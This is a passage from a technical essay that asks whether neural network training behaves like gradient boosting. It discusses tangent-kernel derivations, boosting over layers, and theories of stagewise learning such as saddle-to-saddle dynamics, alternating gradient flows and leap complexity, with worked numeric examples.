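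The LessWrong post *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* presents a related picture, treating a network as a bucket of "circuits", each with a complexity and an amount by which it reduces the error. In this cartoon, training picks up circuits roughly in order of complexity, much as in the growth claim. But each circuit reduces the error by a fixed amount whatever else the network has learned, so the cartoon has no equivalent of the residual, and the post never mentions boosting.

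The post also includes the caveat that learning simple things first doesn't guarantee that a network will learn general rules before special cases. When a network learns to add numbers modulo a prime, for example, it memorizes answers before it learns the general rule, because memorizing one answer is simpler.

### A trained network as a sum of corrections

The residual claim follows from a short derivation by Jeffares and colleagues. It starts by writing the trained network as its initial function plus every change that training made to it:

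$$f_{\theta_T}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_{\theta_t}(x) - f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\right]$$

This equation is exact for any learning rate, and nearly empty, since all the intermediate terms cancel. The content comes from the next step, which replaces each change with a linear approximation. If a step changes the parameters only slightly, the prediction at $x$ changes by about the sensitivity of that prediction to each parameter, times the change in the parameter:

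$$f_{\theta_t}(x) - f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x) \approx \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)^\top(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

Substituting the SGD step for the parameter change gives, for squared loss,

$$f_{\theta_t}(x) - f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x) \approx \gamma_t \sum_{i \in B_t} K_t(x,x_i)\,\left(y_i - f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i)\right)$$

$$K_t(x,x_i) = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i)$$

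Each correction is a step size times the tangent kernel $K_t$ times the residuals. The kernel measures how strongly a step on example $x_i$ moves the prediction at $x$. It is large when the predictions at $x_i$ and $x$ depend on the same parameters in the same way, and negative when a step that raises one prediction lowers the other. With a different loss, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction replaces the residual, as in Friedman's algorithm.

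Boosted trees obey the same formula. A tree fitted to residuals by least squares returns, for any input, the average residual of the training examples in that input's leaf. The boosted predictor is therefore

$$F_T(x) = F_0(x) + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K^{\text{tree}}_t(x,x_i)\,\left(y_i - F_{t-1}(x_i)\right)$$

where $K^{\text{tree}}_t(x,x_i)$ is one divided by the number of training examples in the leaf if $x$ and $x_i$ share a leaf of the $t$-th tree, and zero otherwise. Apart from SGD's use of batches, only the kernel differs. Both kernels also adapt to the data: the residuals determine where each tree splits, and the tangent kernel changes with the parameters, which depend on the labels.

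The four points from the earlier boosting example (inputs 0 to 3, targets 0, 1, 4 and 9) show how much the choice of kernel matters. Suppose the current prediction is 3.5 everywhere. The table compares the next correction, at a learning rate of 0.1, from a two-leaf tree, one full-batch gradient step on a straight line $wx+b$, and the straight line that best fits the residuals. The tangent kernel of $wx+b$ is $(xx_i+1)/4$.

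| $x$ | Residual | Two-leaf tree | Gradient step on a line | Best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.18 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 10 | (no data) | 0.55 | 3.75 | 2.55 |

All three corrections lower the total squared error, from 49 to about 40 or 41. But the gradient step raises the prediction at $x = 1$ to almost 3.9, although the target there is 1. Later steps lower this prediction, and the line eventually settles at $3x-1$, which predicts 2 there. So in a running sum of residual-driven corrections, later corrections can reverse early ones.

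### How good the approximation is

Jeffares and colleagues tested the formula on a three-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer, trained to tell 3s from 5s on 1,000 MNIST images. With small learning rates, the average gap between the formula's predictions and the network's was negligible. A single linear approximation around the starting weights, the usual shortcut in theoretical work, had an error orders of magnitude larger.

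The approximation gets worse as the steps get larger. Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, takes larger steps than SGD and needs a smaller learning rate to compensate. To reproduce a published experiment with unusually large starting weights, Jeffares and colleagues had to cut the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001, and phase it in over the first 100 batches. The approximation describes slow training very well, but at larger learning rates it needs to be checked case by case.

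It also leads to a testable prediction about when boosted trees should beat networks. Earlier benchmarks had suggested that trees have the largest advantage on tables with irregular features, such as columns with a few extreme values. The tree kernel's weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for every input, but the tangent kernel has no such limit. In the example above, the tree's correction at $x = 10$ equals its correction at $x = 3$, while the gradient step's correction is more than three times as large and keeps growing with $x$.

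To test this, Jeffares and colleagues took four tabular datasets with more than 20,000 examples each, including several on house prices. They set aside the examples farthest from the centre of the data, trained networks and boosted trees on the rest, and then mixed growing shares of these unusual examples into the test sets. The trees were more accurate even on test sets with no unusual examples. As the share rose, the network's error grew faster than the trees', and the tangent kernel departed further from its behaviour on the training data. This supports the unbounded kernel as part of the explanation for the trees' advantage, though their lead on test sets without unusual examples must have another cause.

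### Effective parameters

Because each correction is linear in the residuals, one can unroll the whole sum and write any prediction as a weighted combination of the training labels, plus a term from the starting weights:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)\,y_i + c(x)$$

The weights $s_i(x)$ give a measure of complexity, the number of effective parameters, that Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar had earlier applied to trees and linear regression. It is $n$ times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. It equals one for a model that always predicts the average label, where every $s_i = 1/n$, and $n$ for a model that copies the label of a single training example. Unlike a plain parameter count, it can take different values on training inputs and on new ones.

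Jeffares and colleagues first used it on double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 5,000 neurons to tell cats from dogs, using 1,000 small greyscale images from CIFAR-10. The number of effective parameters rose steadily with width on the training images, but on the test images it fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training set perfectly. The largest networks therefore computed simpler functions on new images than some smaller ones did.

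The second application was grokking, in which test performance keeps improving long after a network has fitted its training data. In a polynomial regression task and in a version of MNIST with starting weights six times the usual size, the late improvement coincided with a widening gap between the two counts of effective parameters. With ordinary starting weights, the MNIST network found a good solution in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters.

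The gap resembles the result in Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper, where a linear model stores its memorized corrections in weights that new examples almost never use. The gap is good evidence that corrections can be complicated at the training examples and mild elsewhere. But the measure describes the accumulated sum of the corrections, so it does not show whether the later ones came from a richer class than the earlier ones.

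### Why the residual claim proves little

The straight line in the table satisfies the residual claim exactly. Its prediction is linear in $w$ and $b$, so the linear approximation has no error, and gradient descent builds the predictor as a running sum of residual-driven corrections. But the predictor always remains a line. Allerbo notes that the same update applies to any regression model trained by repeated gradient steps. The derivation needs only the chain rule and small steps, so it holds whether or not a network learns in order of complexity. The hypothesis therefore depends on the other two claims.

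The weak-learner claim is also easy to satisfy if "weak" is read loosely. Each correction is a weighted sum of the functions $K_t(\cdot,x_i)$, one for every example in the batch, so a batch of 100 examples allows at most 100 independent directions. But each function may be as intricate as the network itself. The claim has content only if the early corrections are simple by a measure that researchers choose in advance. The linear phase is evidence that they are, since a sum that stays close to linear must consist of nearly linear corrections or of corrections that cancel. The evidence is thinner after the linear phase, because the 2019 experiments measured the whole predictor rather than the individual corrections. A more direct test would subtract a saved copy of a network from a later copy and measure the complexity of the difference.

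The classes themselves can grow richer only if the tangent kernel changes. Theorists have proved that, in some settings, the kernel stays constant throughout training if the network is wide enough. Every step then draws on the same set of functions, just as every round of standard boosting draws on the same set of small trees. Such a network may still learn simple patterns first, because a fixed kernel fits some patterns faster than others, but that is one of the rival explanations to the gradient boosting hypothesis.

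In practice, the kernel does change. Allerbo cites a 2022 finding by Loo and colleagues that the kernel's complexity increases during training. When Jeffares and colleagues tracked a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the gradients that make up the kernel became more stable as training went on but never stopped changing. So real networks meet a precondition of the growth claim, but this doesn't establish whether richer kernels cause the order of learning.

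### What the full hypothesis looks like when someone builds it

Allerbo's method shows what all three claims would mean together. It applies the residual formula directly, using a kernel that depends only on the distance between two inputs and on a bandwidth parameter. When the bandwidth is very large, correcting the model at one training point shifts every prediction equally, so the model can only learn an average. When the bandwidth is near zero, the correction shifts only the prediction at that point.

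Training begins with a large bandwidth and shrinks it whenever progress on the training data becomes too slow. Allerbo argues that each reduction amounts to starting a new, more flexible learner on the residuals left by the sum of the earlier ones, which makes the procedure "exactly gradient boosting with increasing complexity". On data that were partly straight and partly wavy, the model fitted the straight part first.

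When the bandwidth was tiny from the start, the model fitted 20 noisy points from a sine curve but predicted zero almost everywhere between them. When the bandwidth shrank gradually to the same tiny value, the model fitted the points just as well and also followed the curve between them, because the late corrections were too narrow to disturb the early ones.

On samples of about 100 observations from four real datasets, the shrinking bandwidth also beat a constant bandwidth chosen by cross-validation. The median share of test variance explained rose from 0.68 to 0.77 for computer run times and by 0.02 to 0.05 on the other three datasets. When Allerbo let the bandwidth shrink much more readily, the advantage disappeared on all four datasets, so growing complexity helps only if the simple learners get enough time.

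These results make the growth claim an attractive explanation of why networks generalize, but they are not evidence that networks do anything similar. The order comes from a rule that Allerbo wrote into the algorithm, and ordinary training has no such rule for scheduling the tangent kernel.

### Where network training departs from boosting

A boosted predictor retains its earlier versions. Emami and Martínez-Muñoz can recover each of these faster models by switching off the neurons of their boosted networks in reverse order of creation. An ordinary network has no such order. Every training step changes parameters that all the earlier corrections also relied on, and the separate terms of the telescoping sum exist only in a record of the training run. This makes the claim that "later corrections do not undo earlier ones" hard to make precise. The sum never loses a term, but a later term can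 cancel an earlier one, as the straight line did at $x = 1$.

Weight decay, a common training method, undoes earlier corrections by shrinking all the weights slightly at every step. Jeffares and colleagues show that, with a constant kernel and full batches, this gradually erases each example's past contributions. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.1, a correction retains only about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps, unless new residuals restore it. In the 2019 experiments, networks retained early functions, but they were trained without weight decay. Momentum is a milder departure from boosting, because it makes each step also respond to old residuals, and a changing kernel can reverse their effect.

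Networks may also give less weight to their worst errors than boosting does. If the output passes through a sigmoid, which squeezes it to between 0 and 1, the tangent kernel includes a factor $p(1-p)$ for each training example, where $p$ is the current prediction. With the squared error as the loss, an example with label 0 and prediction 0.99 has almost the largest possible residual, but its pull on the parameters is about 13 times weaker than that of an example with prediction 0.5. The logistic loss avoids this problem because the factor cancels for the training examples.

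For the weak-learner claim, the most important difference between boosting and SGD is how they produce each correction. Boosting fits a learner fully and adds a fraction of it, whereas SGD takes one small step from the current parameters. The resulting corrections can differ in direction as well as size. In the table, the best-fitting line lowers the prediction at $x = 1$, while the gradient step raises it.

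*Simple Linear Neuron Boosting* (Munoz, 2025) shows how to close this gap for individual neurons. Fitting a linear function to the errors that reach a neuron is equivalent to taking a gradient step after "whitening" the neuron's inputs, which means shifting and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the four-point example, replacing the input $x$ with $(x-1.5)/1.118$ makes the gradient step exactly one tenth of the best-fitting line. Plain SGD omits the whitening, so its corrections depend on the scale of the inputs as well as on the residuals.

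Bilal's method takes a similar approach, treating the gradients that reach each layer as residuals and computing the layer's update by solving a boosting problem. SGD is an extreme case of this procedure, so the two are related, but that is only weak evidence that SGD behaves like the typical case.

### AdaBoost as the missing sequence

The 2019 conjecture leaves some functions unspecified, and Sun and Chatain take their candidates for these from AdaBoost, the boosting algorithm that Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995. AdaBoost trains weak classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that the ensemble gets wrong, and combines the classifiers by weighted majority vote. The reweighting serves the same purpose as residuals in gradient boosting.

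Let $G_i$ be the AdaBoost classifier after $i$ rounds and $F_i$ the network at the end of phase $i$. Sun and Chatain propose that, for every $i$,

$$I(F_i;Y|G_{i+1}) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(G_i;Y|F_{i+1}) \approx 0$$

The first condition means that one more round of boosting accounts for everything the network has learned about the label. The second means that the network, one phase later, has all the information the boosted classifier had about the label. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. A known upper bound on this dimension grows with the number of boosting rounds.

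This hypothesis improves on a conjecture that almost any sequence can satisfy, because it specifies both the functions and the measure before anyone looks at the network. It also differs from the growth claim, since AdaBoost draws every weak classifier from the same class and only the ensemble grows more complex.

Sun and Chatain report no measurements, although their abstract and introduction claim experimental support, including a perfect match between the network and a single weak learner in the first phase of training. The body of the paper is a proposal to train a convolutional network to distinguish the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five with over 90% accuracy, save copies of it and of AdaBoost during training, and compare all the pairs. The only figure reproduces plots from the 2019 paper.

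The theorems are sketches too, and one of their assumptions already makes the network's training much like AdaBoost. To carry the argument from one phase to the next, Sun and Chatain assume that the network's batches come from the same reweighted examples that AdaBoost used in that round. Ordinary SGD draws its batches without regard to past errors. A completed proof would therefore cover a network trained on AdaBoost's reweighted examples, whose resemblance to AdaBoost would be much less surprising. A second sketch matches individual neurons, or small sub-networks, to individual weak classifiers, relying partly on hand-picked sub-networks that share few neurons.

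The planned experiment would also need better controls. Even unrelated classifiers overlap heavily when their accuracy is high. If the boosted classifier is right 95% of the time and the network 90%, the boosted classifier would account for 78% of the network's information about the label even if the two were unrelated. Sun and Chatain would also choose the phase boundaries that make both quantities as small as possible, which favours their hypothesis. They plan to compare the results with random classifiers of equal accuracy, but these would make random mistakes, the same flaw as in the 2019 null model. A fairer test would compare the network with boosted trees and with another non-linear model, matched for accuracy.

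### Boosting over layers

Other work compares the rounds of boosting to the successive layers of a network instead of the steps of its training. The comparison is natural for a ResNet because the network sums the outputs of its blocks. Each block corresponds to a weak learner, and the last block corresponds to the last round.

*Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, co-written by Schapire, turns this into an algorithm called BoostResNet. It trains the blocks one at a time, each as part of a shallow classifier, and never trains the full network at once. The main theorem is that training error falls exponentially with the number of blocks if each one does slightly better than a weak baseline. *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception* (2018) also builds a network by adding layers, but derives the layers from gradient boosting with a constant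 learning rate. As in Friedman's experiments, smaller learning rates led to better generalization.

BoostResNet follows AdaBoost, so it has to maintain a weight for every training example. *Residual Networks Behave Like Boosting Algorithms* (2019) removes that requirement by using online gradient boosting, which processes examples as they arrive and fits residuals instead of reweighting examples. The paper's guarantee requires limits on the size of each layer's weights and on how steep the activation functions are. The bound depends only logarithmically on depth, which the paper interprets as a sign that strong performance in the early layers matters most.

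None of this establishes boosting over time. In ordinary training, SGD changes the first and last blocks at every step, so no block fits the residual of finished blocks below it. A network could add a simple correction late in training through its first layer, or a complex one early through its last. Boosting over depth and boosting over time are easy to confuse because the 2019 experiments used networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers as the increasingly complex functions. Those were separate models used for comparison, and their success does not show that the ResNet trained its lower layers first. The methods of Bilal and Munoz work inside layers or neurons, but they repeat the fit at every training step, so they belong with boosting over time.

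### Networks boosted on purpose

If ordinary training were already a form of boosting, one might expect deliberate boosting to produce similar networks with similar accuracy. The published methods give only indirect evidence. BoostResNet's theorem shows that boosting is enough to fit the training data when its weak-learning condition holds, and Emami and Martínez-Muñoz found that the accuracy of their boosted networks on new data levels off as they add neurons. These findings concern what boosting can achieve, but they don't test whether end-to-end training, in which SGD adjusts all layers together, learns in the same way.

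Allerbo's comparisons come closer. On all four real datasets, the shrinking-bandwidth method explained 10 to 36 percentage points more of the test variance than an ordinary network with two hidden layers. But each training set had only about 80 examples, and the two methods used entirely different kernels, so the gap can't be attributed to the order of learning.

In a second experiment, Allerbo trained a neural network while altering its tangent kernel, until each correction affected only the training example it came from. This network fitted the sine curve better than standard networks did, and in fewer iterations, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't get the full benefit of growing complexity. Allerbo calls the result preliminary, and the comparison is uneven because the altered network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and was trained without momentum, while the most complex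 standard network had four layers of 200 neurons and was trained with momentum.

*Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) presents a method that adds up features instead of predictions. Each round adds a small transformation to the network's internal representation, and a linear layer on top turns the total into a prediction. Earlier methods of this kind used SGD to train a shallow network for each transformation, aiming to make it point in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, as a weak learner should. The paper suggests that SGD often fails to preserve that direction, because it can improve the score by making the transformation larger without aligning it any better. If so, SGD can be a poor way to fit a weak learner even when the method is explicitly designed to fit one.

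## Theories in which networks fit one component at a time

The boosting reading needs evidence that each correction is simple by a measure chosen in advance. The best theoretical support comes from mathematical models of training in which a network that starts from very small weights picks up one component at a time, such as a single neuron or a single wave. These theories specify the components, and usually their order, before training begins. They describe stagewise learning, in which the loss stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then flattens again. (This is not Friedman's sense of "stagewise", since many of the networks below readjust their earlier components.)

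Most of these theories describe gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full dataset with infinitely small steps, so they leave out the randomness of SGD's batches.

### The growth of one mode

The simplest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its output depends on the product of the two layers' weights, so it doesn't train like an ordinary linear model. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found exact solutions for how its weights change during training.

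These theories split the target into modes. A mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with a strength $s$. If a network predicts clothing sizes from body measurements, the strongest mode would probably link overall body size to all the clothing sizes, and a weaker one might link leg length to trouser length. The modes come from the singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and the strengths are its singular values.

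To represent a mode, the network needs a first-layer weight $a$ that reads the input direction and a second-layer weight $b$ that writes the output direction. The strength it has learned so far is the product $u = ab$, and the loss from this mode is $\frac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the product obeys

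$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at $u_0$ and levels off at $s$:

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

It reaches half its final height at $t = \ln(s/u_0-1)/(2s)$. For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 that all start at 0.001, the times are:

| Strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
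| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

Each mode is nearly complete by the time the next one becomes noticeable.

The product of two weights causes both the plateau and the sudden rise. Each weight changes at a rate equal to the residual times the other weight. The residual is largest at the start, but both weights are tiny, so they change slowly. At this stage the strength-4 mode doubles about every 0.09 time units. The first doubling adds 0.001 and the tenth adds about 0.5, so exponential growth looks like a long wait followed by a jump. The residual also drives a single-layer model with the same inputs, but that model has no such product. Its learned strength follows $du/dt = s-u$ and rises fastest at the start. From zero, it reaches half height after 0.69 time units whatever the value of $s$, so the model does not learn in stages as the two-layer one does.

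Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. When the strength-4 mode is half learned, the strength-1 mode is 0.8% learned if both started at 0.001, and 22% learned if both started at 0.1.

The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the starting weights keep the modes separate, and that $a = b$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli also simulated linear and tanh networks starting from small random weights, and found similar plateaus and rapid transitions.

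### From saddle to saddle

If both weights are zero, neither changes, because each weight's rate of change is a multiple of the other weight. This point is called a saddle point because the gradient is zero, but the loss falls if the weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient flow slows down near a saddle point, and a network with tiny starting weights begins very close to one.

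The loss also has a saddle wherever the network has fitted some of the modes and has zero weights on the rest. In the example, the path passes close to three saddles before it reaches the minimum. The loss starts near 10.5, then falls to about 2.5 after the first mode, 0.5 after the second and zero after the third. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It depends on the optimizer as well as the network. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that a simplified version of the Muon optimizer grows all the modes at the same rate and avoids these saddles.

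The modes are learned in stages, as in boosting, but each grows independently of the others. The equation for each mode contains only that mode's own strength, so deleting the strength-4 mode from the target would leave the other two curves unchanged. The stages appear because the modes grow from tiny values at different rates. Components can depend on earlier ones, as they do in boosting, only when the components overlap.

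### Greedy low-rank learning

The rank of a matrix is the number of modes with non-zero strength, so it can serve as a measure of complexity. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) studies how to recover an unknown matrix from partial information, such as a table with most of its entries missing. The matrix is written as $UU^\top$, and gradient descent adjusts $U$. Nothing in the model limits the rank, and many matrices fit the known entries, but small starting weights tend to lead to a low-rank solution.

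Li and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from an infinitesimally small start follows the same path as an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
2. Find the rank-one component that would lower the loss fastest.
3. Add a tiny amount of it to the current solution, which raises the rank by one.
4. Run gradient descent on all the components together until it stops.
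5. If a better solution exists, go back to step 2.

For squared loss on a table with missing entries, step 2 is a search for the component that best matches the residual on the known entries. If every entry is known, this picks out the modes one by one in order of strength, as in the linear network. With missing entries, the components overlap and each round's choice depends on what earlier rounds fitted, which makes the process much closer to boosting.

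The equivalence requires a single best component at each round and vanishingly small starting weights. For products of three or more matrices, the proof covers only the early part of training. But Li and colleagues found that greater depth makes the effect much less sensitive to the size of the starting weights, and so more likely to occur at practical scales. They also constructed a counterexample to an earlier conjecture that gradient flow from a small start always finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. So at least in this problem, the stage-by-stage description captures behavior that a penalty on the size of the solution does not.

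Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to transformers in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. They found that the difference between a transformer's current and initial weights gradually increases in rank during training. Their proof assumes diagonal weight matrices and small initial weights, but their experiments show that the pattern can also occur without these simplifications. This is close to the test of subtracting a saved copy of a network from a later copy, but it measures the change in the weights, and a low-rank change in the weights can produce a complicated change in the function.

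### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, offer the most detailed account of how individual neurons take turns. It covers two-layer networks whose output is the sum of their neurons' outputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x) = a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x)$$

Here $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$, and $\sigma$ is a function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. Under squared loss, the neurons affect one another only through the residual $r(x) = y(x) - f(x)$. While a neuron's weights are tiny, it contributes almost nothing to the residual. Kunin and colleagues call such a neuron dormant, and define its utility as its average product with the residual:

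$$\mathcal{U}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f_i(x)\,r(x)\right]$$

Gradient flow makes each dormant neuron increase its utility. For a tiny neuron, the direction of the weights changes much faster than their size, so the neuron turns towards a useful direction well before it has a visible effect on the output. The process approximates training as follows:

1. At the start, all neurons are dormant.
2. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction that correlates with the current residual, and slowly grows. The loss barely changes.
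3. The first neuron to reach a threshold size becomes active.
4. All the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This produces the sudden drop.
5. The drop leaves a new residual, and the remaining dormant neurons return to step 2.

Each cycle resembles a round of boosting, with some important differences:

| | Gradient boosting | Alternating gradient flows |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Fits one weak learner to the residual | All dormant neurons turn towards the residual in parallel |
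| Choice | Depends on the current residual | Depends on the current residual and on growth under earlier ones |
| Size of the addition | Usually a small fraction of the best multiple | Whatever minimizes the loss |
| Earlier components | Frozen | Readjusted in every cycle |

The last row makes the process closer to orthogonal matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method. That method adds the component that best matches the residual, then refits the coefficients of all components chosen so far.

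A small example with two input features illustrates the differences. Both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the target is $2x_1 + x_2$. The model is a diagonal linear network, in which each feature's coefficient is a product of two weights. In the limit where the initial weights approach zero, and with time suitably rescaled, a feature activates when its covariance with the residual, added up over time, reaches 1.

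The covariances start at 2.5 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ activates first, at time 0.4. Its coefficient jumps to 2.5 because it also accounts for part of the effect of $x_2$. By then, $x_2$ has accumulated 0.8 of the 1 required for activation. Its covariance with the new residual is only 0.75, so it activates at about 0.67 instead of 0.5. The coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ then adjust to 2 and 1.

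Boosting with full steps would also start by giving $x_1$ a coefficient of 2.5. In the second round it would add $0.75x_2$ without changing the first term, and it would need further rounds to bring the coefficients to 2 and 1. In the diagonal network, $x_2$ made most of its progress toward activation under the first residual, before $x_1$ had activated. Because of such early progress, a feature can even activate before another that matches the current residual better, which would never happen in boosting.

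Refitting can also remove an early component completely. Kunin and colleagues allow for this in their account, where an active neuron can become dormant again if refitting brings its weights back near zero. Suppose the target is $1.1x_2 + x_3$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are uncorrelated, and a proxy feature $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The proxy has the largest covariance with the target, so it activates first, with a coefficient of 1.26. Its coefficient drops to 0.94 when $x_2$ activates and to zero when $x_3$ does, although its correlation with the final predictions is still 0.85.

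### How far the alternating account has support

Kunin and colleagues' proof that their process matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, the process reduces to greedy low-rank learning, and they conjecture a formula for the order and timing of the stages that fits their simulations. They also apply the process to a simplified transformer with attention but no nonlinear function, trained to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its attention heads, which determine which parts of the input to combine, learn the main directions of variation in the inputs one at a time, from largest variance to smallest.

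In their most interesting test, which is nonlinear, a two-layer network with squared activations learns modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. The network receives each number as a shifted copy of the same template. Here $p$ was 20, and the template was a sum of three waves with amplitudes in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The network's 18 neurons split into groups, one for each wave. The network learned the strongest wave first, which removed about three quarters of the initial loss, and then learned the other two in decreasing order of amplitude.

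The wave with the largest amplitude in this experiment also had the lowest frequency, so spectral bias would explain the result equally well. But Kunin and colleagues' analysis predicts that the network learns the waves in order of amplitude, whatever their frequency. If the highest-frequency wave had the largest amplitude, the network should learn it first. The waves also do not overlap, so refitting leaves the earlier ones unchanged. To make the analysis tractable, Kunin and colleagues assume that all the neurons in a group activate at the same moment.

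These results identify the increasingly complex functions that the 2019 conjecture left unspecified. In a linear network with separate modes, the functions are the best approximations of rank one, two, three and so on. In modular addition, they are sums of the strongest waves. In both cases, as in standard boosting, the components do not become more complex, so these results don't fully support the implicit boosting hypothesis.

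### When one component makes the next one learnable

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study a setting in which the later components are more complex than the earlier ones. The inputs are $d$ random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target depends on only a few of them. The network doesn't know which. Compare an easy target with a hard one:

$$\text{easy: } z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad \text{hard: } z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

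Both targets depend on the same four inputs and have degree 4. On the easy target, the first term gives the network a clear signal about $z_1$ from the start. Once the network's weights respond to $z_1$, the second term makes $z_2$ easier to find, and each later term does the same for the next input. On the hard target, as with the earlier product of two inputs, no smaller set of inputs carries any information, so the network has to find all four at once. The initial signal is of order $d^{-3/2}$, or about 0.001 when $d = 100$.

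Abbe and colleagues call the relevant measure the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one product introduces when the target is written as a sum of products, ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the easy target, 4 for the hard one, and 2 for $z_1 + z_2 + z_2z_3z_4$, whose last product introduces two new inputs. They conjecture that SGD needs about $d$ steps for a leap of 1 and about $d^{k-1}$ steps for a larger leap $k$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs, that would be on the order of 100 steps for the easy target and a million for the hard one. A method with a fixed kernel does not benefit from the staircase and needs on the order of $d^4$ examples for either target.

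In an experiment with $d = 100$, both layers of a 300-neuron network were trained at once with ordinary SGD, using a fresh example at each step. The target was $z_1$ plus the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 inputs. The loss fell in drops separated by plateaus. The network learned $z_1$ in roughly $d$ steps. The next two products, which each introduce four new inputs, took on the order of $d^3$ steps each, and the last, which introduces five, took on the order of $d^4$.

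The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It assumes a two-layer network with normally distributed inputs, trains the first layer before the second, and limits how far the first-layer weights can move. It also applies only to certain targets in which each product contains the previous one. It shows separate stages with the conjectured timing only if successive leaps increase in size.

Leap complexity reveals a limit of the residual claim, because two networks with the same residual can need very different numbers of steps to learn it. Suppose one network has learned the first three terms of the easy target, and another is just starting on the hard target. Both have the residual $z_1z_2z_3z_4$, but with 100 inputs, the first would need on the order of 100 more steps and the second on the order of a million. In boosting, the residual and the class of weak learners determine the next learner,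 whereas in these networks the next correction also depends on the weights that earlier learning has built. This supports the growth claim better than the linear theories do, because each stage lets the network learn functions that would previously have taken too many steps. But the process differs from boosting with a schedule of richer learners, since the early components make the later ones learnable.

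In a related result, *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that SGD can efficiently train a residual network layer by layer on tasks with many labels that form a hierarchy. The first labels are simple functions of the input, and each later one is a simple function of simpler labels. The training algorithm isn't given the hierarchy. Only very deep networks can express some of these tasks, whereas earlier results covered only functions that a circuit of logarithmic depth can compute.

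Daniely argues that such hierarchies are common because human teachers provide detailed labels, which reveal pieces of the procedure that the teachers' own brains use. If so, real data may often contain the intermediate steps that the hard target above lacks. The result shows that learning in order can be very powerful. However, the layerwise schedule imposes that order, and the result does not show that SGD would find it when training all the layers at once.

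### Other architectures

The examples so far use different components: modes, neurons, waves and attention heads. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) unify them in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* by measuring a function's complexity as the smallest number of units a given architecture needs to express it. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected network, a filter in a convolutional network and a head in an attention layer.

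Zhang, Saxe and Latham's explanation has three parts. First, a larger network can stop training wherever a smaller one would, for example with its extra units at zero. These stopping points are usually saddles for the larger network. Second, a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time, because neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. Third, the network has to get close to such a configuration, and two mechanisms can bring it there.

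Linear networks fit one component at a time because of the data. All the neurons grow fastest along the strongest mode, so they align with it and act as a single unit. In networks whose units depend quadratically on their own input weights, such as linear attention, the cause is instead the differences between starting weights. Growth roughly follows $dv/dt = v^2$, so larger values grow disproportionately fast. If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second has only about doubled. One unit therefore becomes large while the others are still small, even if the data favour no direction over another.

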